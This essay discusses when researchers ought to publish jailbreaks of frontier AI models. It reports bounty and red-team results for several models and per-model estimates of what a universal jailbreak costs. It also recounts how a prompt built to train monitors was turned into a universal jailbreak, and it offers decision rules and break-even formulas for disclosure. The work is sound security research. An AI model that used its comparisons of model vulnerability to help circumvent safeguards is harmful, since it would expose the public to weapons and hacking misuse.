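Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a public bounty for breaking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. By 5 June participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that got the model through a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful.

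By those figures, an attempt took 36 seconds on average, so the public bounty is better evidence of protection against quick trial and error than against patient work by specialists. Participants also faced restrictions that a criminal might avoid, such as bans on highly automated attacks and on returning to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them.

Specialists with more time got further. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards, developed a jailbreak on an early version of Opus 4.8 and needed five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic launched. The jailbreak got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but it did not work on most other tasks.

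The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's final safeguards. Within a few hours, its team could get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. These times can't be compared with the seven hours in 2025 to show a trend, because the earlier test concerned biology. The institute also warns that its Fable 5 results were interim, came from methods it was still adapting to long tasks, and don't measure how the model compares with others.

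Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is a modest claim. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that the company aims to make such jailbreaks very hard to produce.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that somebody had bypassed Fable 5's restriction on hacking soon after the launch. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined examples from one researcher and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general public information.

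The US government's order to suspend access followed a separate finding by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the two sides were also partly talking about different things, because a researcher can get a forbidden answer within days of a launch even if nobody can yet build a universal jailbreak.

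A later version, Claude Fable 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs tested the model for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and didn't find a universal jailbreak or get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers got a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the decisive part. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much on their own, but doesn't report testing this.

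The evidence for Fable 5.1 is less independent than the evidence for Fable 5. Trajectory Labs was working under contract to Anthropic. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of testing Fable 5.1 before its release.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports a different kind of figure for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference is to be expected, because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's attack programs had designed prompts of this kind to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attack program that had played no part in Astra's training,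 so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise them.

A refusal rate can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts against Astra would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

For GPT-5.6 Sol it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model that resists one prompt may resist similar ones. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which the attacker adapts over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

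Both tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI adds to the public product, so they understate how hard the product is to break. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well when outsiders tested it in July, so the difference may be large.

### What an attacker pays

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four hosted models. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote a program to recombine them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about hacking and about chemical, biological and other weapons. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost estimate is what an attacker with the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

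| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who improved on the successful attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An attacker would have to build the program first, although some of the successful components were on public forums and took about fifteen minutes to find. Google has released newer models since July, and the result for Google may not apply to them.

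An attacker who wants a particular kind of help can choose the cheapest model able to give it. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs of jailbreaking each of the capable models, the attacker pays

*C* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …).

If all four models can answer a question about chemistry, an attacker can get the answer for $58, so publishing a jailbreak for Fable 5 saves them no more than that. If only the two best-protected models can answer it, publishing the same jailbreak saves the attacker more than $14,000 and may let them do something they otherwise couldn't do at all. The ease argument can therefore hold for one request and fail for another, even when both use the same jailbreak on the same model.

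### How long a capability stays scarce

A hosted model's safeguards can keep a capability scarce only until an open-weight model has it too. After that, a jailbreak for the hosted model gives an attacker little that is new, because users can remove the refusals from their own copies of the open-weight model and switch off any separate filters. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than hosted ones.

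In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Newer estimates vary by subject. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months for hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026), and Sebastian Raschka calculates about three months from general benchmark scores (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026).

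These figures make it possible to estimate how long a published jailbreak adds to attackers' access. Suppose that open-weight models catch up *L* months after a hosted model's release, that a researcher publishes a jailbreak after *t* months, and that the developer needs *f* months to block it. The extra access lasts for

min(*f*, *L* − *t*) months.

If open-weight models lag six months behind a protected model, a jailbreak published one month after that model's release gives attackers up to five months of extra access if the developer can't block it, but only two weeks if the developer blocks it within two weeks of publication. If the lag is three months, a researcher who finds the jailbreak on the day of release and gives the developer the traditional 90 days would publish at about the time open-weight models catch up, so publication would give attackers almost no extra access.

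The lag is a rough limit because it describes average performance on tests. An open-weight model may match a hosted one in general and still be worse at the task an attacker cares about. Its developer may also have removed dangerous material from the training data. The institute has seen early evidence that this can work, but doesn't yet know how precisely it removes dangerous knowledge without harming the model's other knowledge. A hosted model with weak safeguards may also catch up before any open-weight model does, which would shorten the period.

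A few months can still be valuable. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders first learn of a capability and when attackers can use it. During the six or seven months that Epoch AI estimates for hacking, software makers can use the leading models to find and fix flaws in their own software. A universal jailbreak published in the first month would give attackers the same help before most of those flaws were fixed.

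### Where the argument fails, and when it expires

Companies with strong safeguards have concentrated them on biological weapons and serious hacking. The classifiers that protect Fable 5 against hacking don't cover ordinary fraud, and the five hours and ten minutes that Davies reported for a single model reflect the same priorities. Jailbreaks for these companies' models therefore tend to be hardest to build where misuse would be worst. A researcher who has found chatbots easy to jailbreak may have tested requests that the developer had made little effort to block.

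The claim that attacks are easy to build can stop being true when a new model is released. Anthropic built an automated attacker and tested whether it could get models to complete a series of short hacking tasks. It got Opus 4.8, with that model's usual safeguards, to complete 57% of them, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. A researcher could fairly have said in May 2026 that Anthropic's best public model was easy to misuse for such tasks, but a month later that would have been wrong.

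A new model release can also make a jailbreak unnecessary. The Amazon researchers had to bypass Fable 5's safeguards to make it look for flaws in software. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws for any user who supplies the source code, because Anthropic decided that this ability helps defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that allows for such changes. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone who has it can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its severity is zero regardless of the other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious.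 Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The last two scores correspond to difficulty of use and difficulty of discovery. A jailbreak that is easy to obtain is more severe on this scale, but safer to publish according to the ease argument. These are compatible because the scale measures the danger a jailbreak already poses, not the harm that publishing it would add. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, and that only its finder and the developer know, scores zero for how easily an attacker could obtain it. Publishing the method would raise that score to the maximum.

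## When to change the judgement, and what to release then

A researcher who publishes an attack because it is easy to build is relying on facts about particular models at a particular time. Five conditions count against publishing the full method. A new model may make any of them true, and a researcher can check for each before deciding.

| Condition | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| The model offers scarce expertise | People with no training in the subject do clearly better on the harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the unlocked model than with web search or the best open-weight model |
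| The attack defeats safeguards that others have failed to beat | Specialists had spent days on the same safeguards without success, or a bounty for breaking them had gone unclaimed |
| Using the attack takes far less skill than finding it | A colleague who had no part in the work gets it running within an hour from the draft paper, but could not devise it in a week |
| No one can fix it in time | The developer can't name a date for a fix, the attack still works after the fix, or people already have the vulnerable model on their own computers |
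| One success could harm many people | An expert who reads the attack's worst output judges that it would help someone cause mass casualties, say, or shut down a hospital network |

A model can acquire scarce expertise without being trained for it. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it said it had tested its models on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters in designing gene therapies. Without special training for the task, the models did better than systems built to work with proteins. Until then, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Partly because of such results, it was no longer sure this was enough, and it set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Such results also gave anyone with an unpublished jailbreak for ordinary biology questions a reason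 to reconsider whether to publish it.

In hacking, the sign that the judgement should change was that a model could build a complete attack, when earlier models had mostly produced pieces. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into an attack that worked from start to finish. They give this as a primary reason for restricting the model.

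An attack can be much harder to find than to use, even when the finder wasn't looking for one. In August 2025 a safety researcher was generating realistic examples of AI misbehaviour to train systems that monitor AI agents. In September the researcher wondered whether a criminal could repurpose the prompt that produced them. The researcher turned it into a universal jailbreak for one model in two or three hours, then found in about three days of testing that it worked on three of the four leading models tried. Anyone with the finished prompt only had to insert a question. The researcher now advises colleagues to count how many changes would turn a research tool into an attack before deciding to release it.

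A fix comes in time if it reaches users before other people are likely to find the attack. The researcher should rerun the attack on the repaired system, since a developer may have blocked only the example in the report.

None of the five conditions settles the matter alone. If a jailbreak beats excellent safeguards but only produces song lyrics, the researcher can publish it after a short notice period. Novices would gain most from a paper on an attack that is much easier to use than to find. If one success with such an attack could harm many people, the researcher should withhold the method unless it is already public in an equally usable form.

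### Conditions that favour publishing

Attackers' known use of a method is a strong reason to publish it. If victims' records show the same method, withholding it mainly keeps it from defenders. A forum boast or a download count is much weaker evidence of use. Even records from real victims may show only that one group has the method, so the researcher should first publish whatever helps people detect it, and add the working details only if defenders need them.

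A fix that has already reached users also favours publishing. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In a study led by Microsoft, researchers used AI to redesign toxic proteins such as ricin, and found in computer tests that the new versions could get past this screening. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), software from four developers failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers patched it, each program missed only a few percent. The researchers published once the patches were widely in use, but they restricted the most sensitive material, which was sensible because the patched software still missed some sequences.

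Publication is also easier to justify if the people at risk can act on a warning, as Carlini's rule requires, or if defenders have asked for the details and can say how they would use them.

### A break-even calculation

A rough sum shows how these conditions work together. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that publishing an attack enables *N* more people to try it, a share *s* of them succeed, each success costs its victims *c*, and defenders gain *B* from the paper. Then

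net benefit = *B* − *N* × *s* × *c*.

If 200 more people try the attack and 1% succeed, there are two more successful attacks. If defenders gain $1 million, publishing does more good than harm only if each successful attack causes less than $500,000 in damage.

| Share of the 200 who succeed | Successful attacks | Cost per success at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | $1,000,000 |
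| 1% | 2 | $500,000 |
| 5% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 10% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 50% | 100 | $10,000 |

A better model can raise an attack's success rate even if the paper stays the same. Suppose each successful attack costs $100,000. Publishing then has a net benefit of $800,000 at a success rate of 1%, but a net cost of $1 million at 10%.

Two smaller changes can also reverse the verdict together when neither would alone. If the success rate rises from 1% to 4%, the harm is $800,000, and publishing is still worthwhile. If the rate stays at 1% but the cost of each success doubles to $200,000, the harm is only $400,000. If both happen, the harm is $1.6 million, and publishing is no longer worthwhile. A new model could easily have both effects, so a researcher who checks them separately may miss the point at which the verdict changes.

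The same calculation can help decide how much to release. Suppose that a paper without its code would enable 20 more people instead of 200, with the same 1% success rate, and would still give defenders $700,000 of the benefit. Its net benefit is $700,000 − 0.2*c*, compared with $1,000,000 − 2*c* for releasing everything. Releasing everything is best if a success costs less than about $167,000. The paper without the code is best between that figure and $3.5 million, and above $3.5 million the researcher should release neither. Releasing everything still does more good than harm until a success costs $500,000, so someone who checks only for that will release too much whenever the cost is between $167,000 and $500,000.

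These sums fail when the worst outcomes are rare and enormous. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, well above the flip point of $500,000, although nearly every attack falls below it. A researcher who studied 100 past successes would have a 90% chance of seeing only $100,000 attacks, and would then conclude that publishing was safe. For a new kind of attack, there may be no past successes to study.

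They also fail when the harm is irreversible. The formula treats $1 million saved by software companies as full compensation for $1 million lost by other people, and it can't sensibly account for a death or the permanent exposure of private records. For attacks that could kill many people, the researcher shouldn't use the formula to justify publishing the method. For ordinary fraud it is useful, mainly because it shows which estimate matters most. If the estimated cost of a success is within a factor of ten of the flip point, the inputs are probably too uncertain to decide the question, and a partial release is safer.

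### What a researcher can take back

A researcher can't withdraw a published attack from people who have already copied it. Waiting is therefore useful whenever new information is on the way, since the researcher can still publish later.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing has an 80% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 20% chance of doing $3 million of harm. Publishing today would gain $200,000 on average. Suppose also that a three-month test would show which case is true, but the delay would reduce the possible gain to $900,000. The researcher could then publish only if the test showed that publishing would do good, and the average gain would be $720,000. If the test could not tell the two cases apart, publishing after three months would gain only $120,000 on average, less than publishing at once. Delay is therefore justified only if it will answer a question or if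 somebody will make a fix in the meantime.

Withholding can't always be undone either. Someone else may publish first, and publishing later doesn't return the money lost by victims whom an earlier warning would have protected.

Companies that host a model keep more control over it than researchers keep over a method they publish. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored access on 1 July. Nobody could withdraw a published jailbreak or a downloaded model this way. A company can therefore reasonably take a risk with a hosted model that a researcher shouldn't take with a paper, although a suspension doesn't remove answers that users have already saved.

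### Four restricted or partial releases

The researcher who found the universal jailbreak by accident began reporting it in September 2025 to the developers that had someone to contact. The account published the following year gave success rates for 23 models and described the techniques, which were all already in the literature, only in very general terms. It left out the prompt, and a fuller report was available only to AI companies and government institutes that asked for it. The account also reported how much the jailbreak weakened when the researcher removed each of its six parts, but it identified the parts only by number.

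That was a sound division. The prompt met several of the conditions for withholding it, because it took no skill to use, drew out detailed answers about chemical and biological weapons, and still worked on some leading models. But it did not defeat safeguards that everyone else had failed to beat, since the newest Anthropic models tested answered none of the 179 harmful requests. The general description added little because other people had already published the techniques and at least one had independently built a similar jailbreak. Publishing the success rates is more debatable. They may embarrass developers into improving, but attackers can also use them to choose which models to try, as the researcher acknowledged.

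Anthropic faced a different choice with Claude Mythos Preview, because attackers would want the model itself. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) limited it to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company described what the model could do but disclosed few of the flaws it had found, because more than 99% of them had not yet been patched. The restriction would have protected much less if a competitor had offered the same abilities to everyone. But Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing to limit a similar model to a small set of companies.

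In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it decided that they could, and *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. The company cited the bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. It still expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help catch them before anyone used them widely. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the company would widen access further.

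Stating a condition in April was better than stating none, because people then knew what would end the restriction. But the condition contained no number or test, and Anthropic itself judged whether its own product had met it. Outsiders could not tell whether 1,000 hours was enough, or what result would have kept the model restricted.

Microsoft waited longer before publishing its protein study. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by Eric Horvitz, who led the work, lists a first technical report from October 2023, almost two years before the paper appeared in *Science*. In between, the team worked confidentially on the patches with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and governments. The experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Some wanted full openness so that others could repeat the work, and some wanted restraint.

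The Tech (2025) reports that Science rejected the first version they submitted because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the aim was to prevent some people from reproducing it. They solved the problem by sorting the data and code into tiers based on danger. A scientist who wants the sensitive tiers applies to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, and gives a name, an employer and a purpose. Experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the system running. The arrangement also allows material to be declassified once the risk subsides, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

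Most researchers with a jailbreak don't have an endowment or two years to spare, but they can easily copy the useful parts of Microsoft's system. They can ask someone outside the project to decide who gets the code, and write down what would make it safe to release.

The fourth case concerns information about AI development rather than an attack, but it raises the same problem of how to publish a conclusion while withholding the evidence. The evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could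 accelerate other developers. METR published its main conclusions anyway, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full version, and Anthropic refused. In a letter of 4 December 2026, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. Byrne conceded that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

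Byrne's request is close to what Microsoft had arranged in advance. An outside body decides who sees Microsoft's sensitive material, whereas Anthropic makes that decision itself and has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic's stated reason may well be sincere, but the redactions would also protect its lead over competitors, and readers can't tell how much each reason counted.

### What secrecy costs

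When authors withhold evidence, readers have to take their conclusions on trust. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and much unpublished data that other readers couldn't see. An attack paper without its method raises the same problem, since an author could exaggerate the success rate and nobody could check.

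Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the secret. For two months, a group chosen by Anthropic could use a model of the Mythos class to search software for flaws, while a small company outside the group had to wait for others to find and report flaws in the programs it used. Restricting access may have been the best choice available, because opening the model to everyone would have helped criminals too. But it favoured large organisations, and Anthropic, which benefits from deciding who is trustworthy, also sells the product. Developers have similar power over reports of jailbreaks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write in AI Frontiers that developers dispute the severity of findings even from FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

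Secrecy also slows defence, for instance when a confidentiality agreement keeps a researcher from warning a second company. Too much secrecy can lead to careless publication. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that many people who find jailbreaks would rather post them on social media than sign an agreement that could silence them indefinitely.

These drawbacks are a reason to withhold as little as possible, and to let someone check what is withheld. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes roughly this view of METR's assessment. He would have liked fewer redactions and accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, but thinks the US Congress should see the full version. A researcher who withholds an attack method could show it to one independent expert, who would then publicly confirm that it works as described.

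### Keeping the judgement up to date

Before seeing the results, a researcher should write a note of what would change the decision. Someone who has spent six months on an attack and found that it works well will be tempted to decide that the threshold had always been higher. The note should include a number where possible. With invented details, it might read: "We made this decision on 5 December 2026 for Model X with its current safeguards. We will publish the method and withhold the prompts. We will also withhold the method if at least 5% of novices complete our test task, or if an outside expert judges that any of the model's answers would help someone cause mass casualties."

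The 5% comes from the earlier calculation, where it was the success rate at which the decision changed for an attack that costs its victims $100,000 each time. If the true success rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 novices will all fail, so a small trial with no successes is weak evidence that publishing is safe. The trial would need at least 59 novices to bring the chance that they all fail below 5%. A researcher who can't run a trial that large should acknowledge that the success rate is unknown and release less.

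The note needs a date and a model name because a judgement about one model may be wrong about the next. The universal jailbreak from 2025 got Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to answer nearly all of the 179 harmful requests when it didn't reason first. Its successor, Kimi K3, answered about 20% without reasoning and none with it. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak in late 2025, but later Grok models mostly resisted the same prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained very vulnerable, especially to requests about hacking.

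The researcher should recheck the judgement after each major model release, including open-weight releases. A more capable hosted model may make an old jailbreak more dangerous, while an open-weight model that catches up may remove much of the reason for keeping the jailbreak secret. The researcher can rerun the attack, repeat the novice test if the model has improved at the task, and check whether a current model can devise the attack unaided.

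Someone without a stake should then review the answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it for money. The equivalent for an attack paper is a reader who won't be an author, doesn't work for the developer, and isn't competing to publish something similar. They should see the note with the original threshold as well as the results, because the most likely mistake is to move the threshold.

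A recheck after publication can achieve less, but the authors can still stop maintaining their code, decline to adapt it to the new model, warn that model's developer, and hold back the follow-up paper. A recheck may also show that they can release material they withheld. Before releasing it, they should test the old models as well as the new ones, because people keep copies of open-weight models, and a prompt that no longer works on any model a company sells may still work on those copies.
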